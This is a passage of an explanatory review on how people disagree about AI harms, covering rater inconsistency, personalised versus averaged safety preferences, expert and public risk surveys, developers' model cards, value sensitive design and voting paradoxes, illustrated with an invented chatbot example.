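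This is a serious problem for anyone who treats each rating as a considered opinion. But the 18.6% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary requests, because a small change in the average can reverse the majority on a borderline prompt. Removing inconsistent raters may also remove some real opinions. Someone who has seen both good and bad come of frank advice about drugs might rate inconsistently because they are torn.

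Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some disagreement reflects real values. They want researchers to check that a person's answers stay much the same over time and when the wording changes before building a system around those answers.

More expertise wouldn't necessarily bring agreement. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's responses on mental health. The reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.27, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. The experts disagreed most about the responses with the highest stakes. The study attributes the disagreement to different clinical approaches, which would mean that the experts differed on principle and weren't careless. However, three people are too few to show how experts in general would differ.

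### Why an average can fit nobody

Suppose two people rate the harmfulness of the same request at 20 and 80. The average is 50, although neither thinks the request is moderately harmful. A model that predicts 50 for both has a mean absolute error (the average size of its mistakes) of 30 points. A model fitted to each person separately could predict both ratings exactly.

Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish a compromise that suits nobody from siding entirely with one person. A model that predicted 20 for both people would be exactly right about one and wrong by 60 about the other, which also averages 30. If a third person also rated the request at 20, ignoring the person in the minority would score better than meeting them part of the way. Predicting 20 for everyone would give an average error of 20, while predicting the new average rating of 40 would give about 27.

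Li and colleagues tested how well AI models could predict the PluriHarms ratings. They gave most of the models 100 of the prompts with ratings attached, then asked them to predict ratings for the other 50. The attached ratings were either those of the person whose judgements the model had to predict or the average of all the raters. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.195 means that predictions were off by an average of 19.5 points out of 100.

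| Model | Error when fitted to individuals | Error when fitted to averages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.195 | 0.256 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.196 | 0.254 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.201 | 0.250 |
| SafetyAnalyst, a specialised safety model | 0.311 | 0.361 |

The team calculated each model's error separately for every rater and then took the mean across raters, according to an appendix. Both columns therefore measure error against individual people's ratings, not the average rating, and differ only in the examples the model saw. GPT-5's predictions were about six points closer to a person's rating when it had seen that person's own ratings, which reduced its error by almost a quarter.

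Average ratings, by contrast, barely helped as examples. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.263 with no examples and 0.254 with the averages. Random guessing had an error of 0.386. WildGuard, a safety model, did slightly worse, at 0.403, when it could only label prompts safe or unsafe, because a yes-or-no answer is always far from a rating of 50.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better, but the raters' own inconsistency may limit how much. If a person's two ratings of the same prompt would differ by 15 points, no model could predict them much more closely than that. Nobody asked the raters to judge the same prompts again a week later, so we don't know how consistent they are.

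The improvement from individual examples is good evidence that people's ratings follow personal patterns, which pure carelessness would not produce, but some of those patterns may have little to do with values. A model could reduce its error just by learning that Ana rarely goes above 60 and Ben uses the whole scale. The published errors don't show how much of the improvement comes from this and how much comes from learning what Ana and Ben object to.

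### The case for personalised safety

If people's judgements differ and a model can learn them, a company could fit its safety rules to each user. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers who train on averaged preferences serve an "average user" who may not exist. Suppose 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications. A model trained on the combined preferences will learn to be direct, and the 40% will get worse service every time.

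The same argument applies to borderline harms. A single filter may block a historian's questions about extremist propaganda and let through jokes that another user finds degrading. Personal settings could help both without either having to persuade the other.

Gârbacea describes personalisation as an improvement that makes some users better off and none worse off. This is plausible for tone, length and technical detail, and may even be true of swearing, but it leaves out people who don't use the system.

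In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) focus on differences in users' circumstances instead of their opinions. They asked three leading models of 2025 general questions about health and money, then had another model grade the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. Without any information about the user, it graded the answers about 5, or "safe". Given the profile of a highly vulnerable person, such as someone with heavy debts, a chronic illness and little support, it graded the same answers about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Including some of this information in the question, as a real user might, did not fully close the gap.

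An AI model did all the grading, and the team did not formally check its grades against those of human experts, so the exact scores mean little. The direction of the results is still believable, since advice to take a small financial risk is more dangerous for someone with no savings.

Personalising a system to someone's opinions can conflict with personalising it to their vulnerabilities. If someone with an eating disorder, like the person in Chandra and colleagues' survey, rated diet advice as harmless, a system fitted to their opinions would provide it, while one fitted to their vulnerability would withhold it. The second system would protect them better, but it would have to know about the illness and overrule their judgement.

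### What a user's judgement leaves out

Perfectly predicting what a user considers harmful does not protect other people. Maya might rate the harm of the note about Jonas's panic attacks at 10, because she told the chatbot about them out of concern for him. Jonas might rate it at 80. A system fitted perfectly to Maya's ratings would keep the note. The boy who makes a fake nude picture of a girl is a worse case. He may well see little harm in it, in which case a filter trained on his views would allow it.

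Kirk and colleagues point out in their discussion of PRISM that people's preferences can conflict with the interests of others, and sometimes with their own interests.

Background information about a user can also lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) presents a test for this problem.

PluriHarms also asked raters only how harmful a request was, not what the assistant should do about it. Two people could both rate the question about self-harm 60, yet one might want the assistant to refuse while the other wants it to answer and include a helpline number. Someone might consider a request harmful and still think that adults have a right to an answer. A model that predicts the ratings correctly therefore still needs a rule for how to respond to a request with a given rating.

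Supporters of personalisation mostly reply that it should have limits. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which the same safety rules apply to everyone and users can adjust the rest. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) had already suggested three levels: national or international rules at the top, the company's rules below them, and users' choices within both. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which released a large collection of people's preferences, likewise does not recommend that models follow every one of them.

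Some developers already have rules of this kind. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces part of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models. That part compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't break the safety codes that protect other people. It also warns against assuming that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a more formal limit on how much accommodating one person can worsen results for the rest. The developer looks for the system that best satisfies everyone's preferences overall, provided that, for each person, the average result for everybody else is no more than a set amount below what it would be under a reference system.

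The word "average" is a problem here too. Suppose that accommodating Maya lowers Jonas's well-being by 50 points and that 999 other people lose nothing. The average loss across the 1,000 people is 0.05 points, which would be below almost any limit. The same work includes another rule, which sets a minimum level of well-being for each person and gives more weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This rule would do more for Jonas, but only if the developer counts him among the people affected.

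Limits are easiest to set at the extremes, where the PluriHarms raters mostly agreed. For example, users don't need a personal setting for child trafficking. Between the extremes, it would help to ask who bears the harm as well as how bad people think it is. A user's own judgement is a reasonable guide to swearing, dark humour or frank advice that affects only that user, if they are an adult and not in crisis, but a poor guide to what a system may do with somebody else's face, voice or medical history.

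A single conversation can include both. When Maya tells the chatbot how she feels, her settings could reasonably control how blunt it is and how much it remembers. Once she mentions Jonas, she would also be deciding something for him through those settings.

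## Whether experts and the public rank the risks differently

Companies and regulators mostly ask experts which harms to prevent first. Users have described harms that experts' lists lacked, such as grief for a withdrawn chatbot, but this doesn't show that users would rank the harms differently. To find out, researchers would have to ask both groups the same questions, and they seldom do.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

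*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method to rank AI risks. In a Delphi study, people answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone eminent, and the repeated rounds let people clear up misunderstandings.

The team ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished all three. The experts rated the 24 subdomains in the MIT repository, from toxic content to AI welfare. They rated severity, vulnerability and responsibility only for the risks they knew about, and between 34 and 163 people had the relevant expertise for each risk.

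To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. For example, 10% on negligible, 20% on minor, 30% on substantial, 30% on severe and 10% on catastrophic gives an average severity of 3.1. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or something supposedly comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments take no extra precautions.

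| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (reckless racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The order of these five means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first from the last and the margins of error for the chance of catastrophe overlap. It is more striking that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Assuming cost-effective precautions, they rated every risk as less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

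These figures may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

The scale also includes some debatable comparisons. It puts a million deaths on the same level as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society were flourishing. Another wrote that AI scams had already passed the catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently after spreading the $100 billion over five years. Someone who took the threshold to mean a single disaster costing $100 billion would have answered a different question.

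The experts also rated seven kinds of people and organisations from 1 to 5 for vulnerability, meaning how exposed they were to a risk and how badly it would hurt them. Users and affected parties got a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while companies that provide computing power and data mostly got 2. The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors of the economy.

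Developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it, such as regulators, scored 4 or 5 on responsibility for most risks, while affected parties scored only 2 or 3. Under these ratings, Jonas is highly vulnerable but has little duty to protect himself, which seems right because he doesn't know that the note about him exists.

### Why overreliance moved up the list

At the end, all 272 experts could choose up to three risks that concerned them most from the list of 24. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). These shares are above the 12.5% expected for each risk if everyone had picked three at random, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose weapons and cyberattacks.

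The wording of the list affected the ranking. Someone worried about AI's effect on the truth could choose disinformation, loss of consensus reality or false information. If the first two had been one category, between 22.1% and 43.7% of the experts would have chosen it, depending on how many had picked both, and it could easily have ranked first.

Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI and unsafe trust in it, ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have noticed risks outside their own field more, or that the severity scale did not measure something they cared about.

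The second explanation is plausible because the scale has no separate area for psychological harm among its ten, which include deaths, money, the environment, civil rights and privacy. An expert who thought that millions of teenagers would become as attached to a chatbot as Maya is would have had trouble recording that on the scale. One participant feared "a gradual erosion of human agency and critical judgment", which is just as hard to express in casualties or dollars.

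Different people also produced the two rankings. Only the 111 experts who claimed knowledge of overreliance could rate its severity, whereas everyone could choose it as a concern. Perhaps the specialists knew that the danger was smaller than it looked, or they were as concerned as everyone else but the severity scale didn't capture it. Comparing the specialists' own top three concerns with their severity ratings would help show which explanation is right.

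### What the experts disagreed about

Saeri and colleagues think that disagreement about vulnerability is mostly about facts, which better evidence could settle, and that disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. The distinction is useful, but the experts' comments don't fit it neatly.

On fraud, one expert rated governments and regulators "minimally responsible", arguing that judges aren't responsible for the crimes that come before them. Elsewhere in the study, another said they had "extreme responsibility" because they have to protect the public. Both wanted governments to hold companies to account, but they understood "responsibility" differently. The study defined it as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, which don't always occur together, since a judge has an obligation to deal with a burglary but didn't cause it.

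Other disputes were more clearly about values. One expert thought that users should bear more responsibility for biased results than the developers of general-purpose AI. The expert compared those developers to knife makers, who would have to sell blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. Others put the main responsibility on developers because they choose the design and the default settings. More data on bias wouldn't settle how to divide the blame between developers and users.

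Judgments about vulnerability also depend partly on values. An expert has to decide whether Maya's attachment is a harm at all before saying how badly overreliance would hurt users.

The experts agreed most at the ends of the scale. They reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The definition of consensus may have contributed to this. It required at least 90% of answers to be within a point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly (the supplement says more than 50%). A median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, the top of the scale, whereas a median of 3 is possible even if fewer than half chose 3.

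### What 960 people noticed

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the study of 499 incidents, surveyed 960 adults in the United States through Prolific in the summer of 2025 to test what ordinary people notice. The sample was close to the population in age, sex and ethnicity but had more experience of AI: 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in another survey.

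The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about Waso, an invented chatbot, to illustrate 12 ways generative AI fails. Each participant read one scenario in one of two formats. The first described only a use, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend with an allergy is coming to dinner, and participants said what might go wrong and what it might lead to. The second format added the failure, such as a recipe that includes a cereal containing nuts, and participants only had to suggest a consequence.

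When people had to think of a failure themselves, about 28% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% mentioned hallucination. They rarely mentioned malicious use or how companies collect training data, although both are common in incident reports. One participant described AI as "non biased and fact based".

The survey's framing, and not just ignorance, may explain this. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine using Waso themselves, and few people who imagine cooking for a friend would also imagine committing fraud. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their eight experts only checked that the scenarios illustrated the intended failures. They didn't take the survey, so nobody knows how many of them would have mentioned data collection when asked about a recipe.

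The harms people named depended on how the researchers asked. Before seeing the scenarios, participants explained their general opinion of AI's impact. Of these answers, 43% were entirely positive, and the most common worries were lost jobs (13%), environmental damage (12%) and weaker creativity or critical thinking (10%). When given a scenario, participants also thought of injuries, financial losses, legal trouble, and punishment at school or work for using AI. They tended to name the same harms whether or not the scenario included a failure, so a company looking for harms could probably describe how people will use a product, without including a failure, and ask what might happen.

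The survey is less useful for deciding which harms come first. The public's worry about jobs and the experts' worry about weapons don't show that the two groups have different priorities, because they answered different kinds of questions. The experts chose from a list that included weapons, while the public answered an open question about a technology that most of them use for everyday tasks, and hardly anyone would think to mention a risk like "competitive dynamics" in response.

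The two studies reached similar conclusions about who should be responsible for addressing AI's harms. When Li and colleagues asked participants, 49% named government or regulators and 47% named AI companies, while 12% named users and 7% named the general public. About 30% wanted several groups to share the work. The experts also gave the most responsibility to developers and governing bodies. Some participants expected users to check what a chatbot told them, but others said companies would first have to explain the chatbot's limits.

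### What developers write down

Developers don't necessarily write about the same risks as other experts, even though they know their own systems well. Many developers who share models on the website Hugging Face publish a "model card", a page that describes a model and its limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the blank template in place.

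The team used GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risk from the rest, then removed repeats to get 2,863 different risks. They compared the mentions with the 967 risks then in the MIT repository, which they treated as the researchers' view, and with 869 cases in the AI Incident Database. The table gives the share of each source that fell into four of the MIT domains.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
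|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction, including overreliance | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxicity (44% of mentions, against 27% of incidents) and about technical failures and limitations (37% against 24%). They wrote little about misuse. In one card, developers warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces" but didn't mention that a fraudster could use them. Researchers wrote more about it, though Rao and colleagues still think researchers neglected fraud and misinformation. The incidents included few of the slow social harms that researchers worry about and that news reports tend to miss.

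Shares of entries in the MIT repository don't measure how serious anyone thinks a risk is, so it is too strong to say that researchers "neglected" a risk. In the developers' data, each risk appears about 13 times on average, largely because people who adapt a model often copy its card. The developers' percentages, including the 44%, therefore partly measure which cards people copied most.

A developer may also be very worried about unemployment but think that a speech recogniser's model card is the wrong place to mention it. The missing privacy warnings are harder to excuse, since a model's design and training data affect what private information it leaks.

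### Surveys that ask both groups the same questions

In 2025, Loakman and Lin put the same questions to 76 practitioners, who research or build AI, and 212 members of the public (*Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026).

| Answer | Practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society is negative now | 46% | 83% |
| AI's effect on society will be negative in future | 51% | 77% |
| AI brings no net benefit to any of the areas listed | 21% | 56% |
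| Companies should not train AI on copyrighted work without consent | 64% | 90% |
| Companies should be allowed to do so | 31% | 4% |

The public was much gloomier about AI, but the two groups broadly agreed on which areas it helps and which it harms. Respondents were most negative about its effect on the reliability of information. The groups differed most over the benefits. Two to four times as many practitioners as members of the public saw a positive effect on research, healthcare, education, entertainment and creativity.

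If this pattern holds more widely, consulting the public would change the threshold for acceptable risk more than the ranking of risks. People who agree that false information is worse than bad art can still disagree about whether either is bad enough to justify delaying a product.

The pattern may not hold, because the sample was small and far from random. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and most participants lived in Europe. The areas in the study were also broad, such as healthcare, so two people could both worry about healthcare but fear different things.

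A much larger American survey also found a difference in mood. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* covers 5,410 adults, surveyed in August 2024, and a separate sample of AI experts. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts.

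Yet Pew Research Center (2025) reported that experts and the public both wanted more personal control over AI and feared that regulation would fall short. Both groups also doubted that AI would be good for news and elections, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Optimism about AI may therefore be a weak predictor of whether someone wants it regulated.

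These experts seem much more optimistic than those in the Delphi study, but the results depend a good deal on which experts researchers recruit. Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk, while Pew sampled AI experts more generally.

### Knowledge, exposure or values

Suppose an expert rates overreliance as a minor risk and Maya's father rates it as a serious one. They may differ in knowledge, because the expert has read studies that the father hasn't. They may differ in exposure, because the father watches his daughter talk to a chatbot every evening and would have to live with the consequences. Or they may agree about what is happening to Maya but differ in values, because the father cares more about her independence and the expert more about relieving her loneliness.

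When experts and the public rank risks differently, the right response depends on the reason. If one group knows less, better information could close the gap, though that group may be the experts. If the groups differ in their exposure to the system, that is a reason to consult the people who live with it. If they still disagree after that, somebody has to choose between their values.

Loakman and Lin favour a mixture of the first two responses. They want the public to learn more about AI and practitioners to listen more to people outside the industry. But their data give little support to the idea that knowledge explains the difference. About 30% of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and these respondents' answers didn't differ significantly from everyone else's. This is weak evidence, since it concerns roughly 64 people and someone can work in technology without knowing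 much about AI.

The explanations are hard to separate. On the copyright question, for example, any of them could produce the gap between 31% and 4%. Practitioners may know more about how difficult it is to get permission for billions of documents. They also gain from easier access to data, as Loakman and Lin point out, while other people may lose work to the resulting models. Or practitioners may care less about an author's right to refuse.

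Exposure would explain some of the other results. Li and colleagues' participants, nearly all of them users, noticed the faults that users see. Non-users mentioned data collection more often, but that concern could be a cause of their non-use rather than a result of it, since someone who thinks companies stole their training data has a good reason not to use the product. Exposure also seems to explain the difference between developers and researchers in the model-card study, because developers see test results and rarely see what strangers do with a model. However, Rao and colleagues compared documents, which can't show why their authors left something out.

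It helps to ask separately how likely an outcome is and how good or bad it would be. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) does this with 71 short scenarios, which academic AI experts and members of the public rated for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. If two groups think an outcome is equally likely but value it differently, ignorance of its likelihood can't explain the difference, though different knowledge of its effects might. In an earlier comparison described in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), American voters rated large-scale risks to society as both more likely and more damaging than experts did.

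Researchers can also test the effect of knowledge directly by giving people information and seeing whether their answers change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes one such survey at Harvard University, which compared people who already knew the subject with people who didn't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined how safety arguments affected the views of 111 AI experts. Both papers deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, so they can't explain why people disagree about copyright or overreliance.

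To show that groups disagree because of their values, a study would have to give them all the same facts. For example, researchers could tell experts, parents and teenagers that a chatbot will relieve the loneliness of 1,000 teenagers and cause ten others to drop their friends, and then ask whether the company should release it. If everyone understood and believed the figures but the groups still gave different answers, the cause couldn't be different estimates of those effects. None of the studies of experts and the public described here did this.

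## Ways to decide when stakeholders still disagree

Suppose experts, parents and teenagers have the same facts about a companion chatbot and still disagree about whether the company should release it. The company has to decide anyway, since holding the product back is also a decision. Designers, economists and philosophers have proposed procedures for cases like this. The procedures differ mainly in how much power they give to a small group with strong objections, and in who sets the rules.

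### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is an approach to building technology that takes people's values into account from the start. Researchers have developed it since the mid-1990s, and some companies now recommend it for generative AI. In IBM's guidelines, *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) tell designers to "identify and resolve value tensions" and suggest this approach for doing so.

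Value sensitive design combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations, which designers repeat as a product develops (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017, *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*). In a conceptual investigation, designers work out who has a stake in the product and what the values involved mean. In an empirical one, they study people and their circumstances through interviews, surveys or experiments. In a technical one, they examine how the technology helps or hinders those values.

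For Maya's chatbot, the conceptual work would include deciding what privacy means when one person passes on another's secret. The empirical work would include interviews with Maya, her father and teenagers in Jonas's position. Engineers could test whether the chatbot can keep track of Maya's mood without storing anything about the people she mentions. If it can, part of the conflict disappears without anyone giving way, which is a good reason to look for better designs before asking people to choose between bad ones.

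Jonas would count as an "indirect stakeholder", the method's term for an affected party who rarely or never uses the system. *Value Sensitive Design*, an early paper on the method, already considered such people in a case study of large office screens that served as a "window" on the outside world. The view might make workers feel better, but the people walking past outside were on camera. By contrast, when Weisz and colleagues explain value tensions, they mention users, the people who build the product and the people who buy it, groups that don't include Jonas.

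Including everyone creates a different problem. In theory, every person on the planet could be an indirect stakeholder, as *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out, and the method leaves it to the researcher to decide who has priority. Friedman and colleagues suggest listing as many indirect groups as possible, then giving priority to those the system affects strongly, especially if there is a moral issue, or to large groups it affects somewhat. Jonas would probably make the list, but a researcher could then rank him below Maya without breaking any rule. *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) likewise describes finding a fair and open way to weight a community's values as quite challenging.

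*Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits, who argues that designers can't tell moral values from "mere preferences, wishes and whims" if they simply ask stakeholders for their values. Maya's wish for a livelier voice and Jonas's wish to keep his panic attacks private could end up on the same list. Manders-Huits wants designers to adopt an explicit ethical theory to separate moral values from preferences. This would help with the livelier voice, which hardly any theory would treat as a moral matter, but it would help less with a real moral conflict, because the stakeholders may not accept the designer's theory.

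### Blocking what some people strongly oppose

Value sensitive design includes one procedure that produces a decision, called "value dams and flows". Designers first remove any option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly oppose (the dams), then favour the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows). Miller and colleagues used the procedure in 2007 to choose features and policies for a large software organisation's shared store of code and knowledge, where privacy and anonymity had to coexist with people's reputations.

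Another project shows why strong objections deserve special treatment. Researchers showed people with heart implants rough models of security systems, including a password tattooed on the skin, and ruled out the designs that patients found objectionable. If most patients had mildly favoured the tattoo and a few had been horrified, an average rating might have hidden the strong reaction of those few.

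The result depends on how many objections it takes to block an option. In this invented example, the company that makes Maya's chatbot surveys 200 people about three features.

| Feature | Strongly oppose it | Want it | With a 10% limit | With a 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot remembers everything | 15% | 70% | Blocked | Passes |
| Chatbot remembers one week | 4% | 40% | Passes | Passes |
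| Chatbot warns a parent if a teenager seems in danger | 25% | 55% | Blocked | Blocked |

With a 10% limit, the company would build the one-week memory. With a 20% limit, it would build the full memory, because more people want it, even though everyone's views are the same in both cases. A low limit protects small groups, while a high one gives more people what they want, so choosing the limit is itself a value choice. Friedman and colleagues call the right percentage an open research question and report that projects have used about 7% to 10%. The choice within that range can still matter in a small group, since one person out of 13 (7.7%) could block a feature at 7% but not at 10%.

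Whom the company surveys matters just as much. Suppose the 200 people are 160 users and 40 non-users, and all 30 who strongly oppose the full memory are non-users. If the company had surveyed only users, it would have found no strong opposition. If it had surveyed 100 of each and the same share of non-users had objected, 37.5% of respondents would have been strongly opposed and the feature would have failed at either limit.

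The make-up of the group also matters for less obvious reasons. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) cites surveys in which white men rated similar behaviours as less risky than women and non-white men did. It also notes that people tend to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Existing users might therefore object strongly to losing the full memory, although they would never have asked for it if the product had launched without it.

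Sometimes the procedure rules out every design under consideration. If 12% of people strongly opposed the full memory and another 12% strongly opposed the short one, a 10% limit would block both. The company would then have to find a third design or leave the feature out. Leaving a feature out can be a good result. Researchers working on a phone safety app for parents and teenagers used dams and flows to work out when the app should not collect certain data about the teenagers and pass it to their parents. But leaving a feature out can also do harm, because a chatbot that never warns anyone will miss some crises.

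A group can run the procedure as a discussion instead of a survey. In *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), developers and outside stakeholders go through the proposed requirements together, change those that cause tension and accept them once the group agrees. People can then clear up misunderstandings and improve a feature before rejecting it. However, a lone objector may give in to the group, or to a manager in the room, whereas an anonymous survey would have counted the objection.

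### Two applications from 2026

One way to start is with a table of conflicts. For *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) drew one up before interviewing 18 designers who use generative AI. The table covers designers, their company, AI developers and the people who use the finished product. It lists a benefit, a harm and a tension for each value. For example, the entry for efficiency is that designers may finish faster with AI but overlook important problems.

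The researchers wrote the table themselves, partly from published work, and used it to prepare the interviews, so it is not evidence of what the four groups think. Five of its ten rows concern designers and only two the product's users. This suits a study of designers but makes the table a lopsided starting point for settling a dispute. The table also has no rule for choosing between the two sides of a tension.

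The designers' work shows why such a table might still be useful. Each designer picked one value from a list of ten and had 20 minutes to sketch an AI product around it. One who picked sustainability sketched a tool that would probably need continual data collection and retraining, but didn't mention the computing this would take. Another picked autonomy and sketched a system that checks designs against an organisation's standards, but showed no way to overrule it. They may have noticed these conflicts and left them out because they had little time and only one value to design for. But real products also begin with a single selling point, and a list of competing values might have prompted the second designer to add an override button.

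*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026) recommends keeping tensions between values visible and open to interpretation, so that people from different disciplines can negotiate them and record their reasons. It warns that teams used to settling things quickly may find this disorienting.

The other application involved members of the public. In January 2025, wildfires in Los Angeles County destroyed more than 16,000 structures. Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues (2026), in *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints*, asked residents about a planned phone app that would estimate a home's fire risk from photographs. Nobody had yet built the model behind it, so the residents' answers could still affect what data it would use. The researchers surveyed 30 people, seven of whom also attended a 90-minute online meeting.

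They organised the results under nine headings, such as privacy and fairness across neighbourhoods. Under each, they listed what residents had told them, what the app should therefore do and what might go wrong if it didn't. For example, 18 of the 28 people who answered a question about their concerns chose privacy or data security. They therefore required the app to explain how it uses and stores photographs before anyone uploads one, and to let people delete them.

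Some disagreements were easy to settle. About half the residents wanted to see their risk as a colour, and the rest preferred a number or a descriptive label, so the researchers decided the app should show all three.

Insurance was harder to settle. Some residents hoped the app would help them keep their homes in good enough condition to stay insured. Others feared that insurers would get the results and use the information against them. Hosseini and colleagues propose that the app should not connect to insurers by default, but should let residents export their own records. This is better than a majority vote because each household can choose for itself. That advantage may not last, though. If insurers began asking every customer for a report, homeowners who kept theirs private might look like bad risks and feel pressure to share because others had.

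Residents in the study thought a fair score should take account of overgrown plants and poor maintenance next door. But the neighbour may never have agreed to let an app assess their garden, which puts them in much the same position as Jonas. The study doesn't discuss this conflict between neighbours.

Only three of the 30 people lived in the areas that prompted the study, all of them in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades. The researchers also wrote the requirements themselves and haven't yet tested them in a working app. They call the requirements provisional and plan to involve the worst-affected communities next. With samples this small, a 10% dam would let three people in the survey, or any one person at the meeting, block a feature.

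### When majorities go round in a circle

A vote may not produce a ranking, even though it seems simpler than these other methods. Suppose the company is deciding which of three harms to work hardest to prevent: an unhelpful refusal (R), a missed crisis (M) or a privacy leak (P). It asks three groups of equal size to rank them.

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | M | P |
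| 2 | M | P | R |
| 3 | P | R | M |

Groups 1 and 3 put R above M, so R beats M by two to one. Groups 1 and 2 put M above P, so M beats P by two to one. But groups 2 and 3 put P above R, so P beats R by two to one. Each harm loses to one of the others, and the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this problem in 1785.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the company first holds a vote between R and M, R wins and then loses to P. If it starts with M and P, M wins and then loses to R. A manager who wanted to spend the budget on reducing refusals could get that result by choosing the order.

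With these three rankings, the majorities form a cycle whenever every group has less than half the votes, so the groups don't have to be equal. If they have 40, 35 and 25 members, two reasonable voting methods pick different winners from the same ballots. If the option with the most first choices wins, R is chosen with 40. If each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, M wins with 110 points, against 105 for R and 85 for P.

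The example shows that a majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when each person's are consistent, so "what the public wants most" may have no answer until someone chooses a voting method. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always give a consistent overall ranking and also meet three mild conditions. The method must respect unanimous preferences, must not let one person dictate the result, and must rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

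Voting may still be useful, and cycles may be uncommon. If more than half the voters share a ranking, there is no cycle. Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Group 1 might think R and M are almost equally bad, while group 2 thinks a missed crisis is far worse than anything else. Ratings would capture some of this, but people use rating scales differently. The company needs a ranking only when reducing one harm makes another worse or takes money from work on the other.

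Majority voting works better when the options lie along a single scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own favourite. For example, when choosing the acceptable chance of a leak, Maya sets the highest limit, her father a lower one and Jonas zero. This assumes that Maya opposes a lower limit because it would make the chatbot less useful. In pairwise votes, her father's limit beats Maya's with Jonas's support and beats Jonas's with Maya's support, so the middle position wins and there is no cycle.

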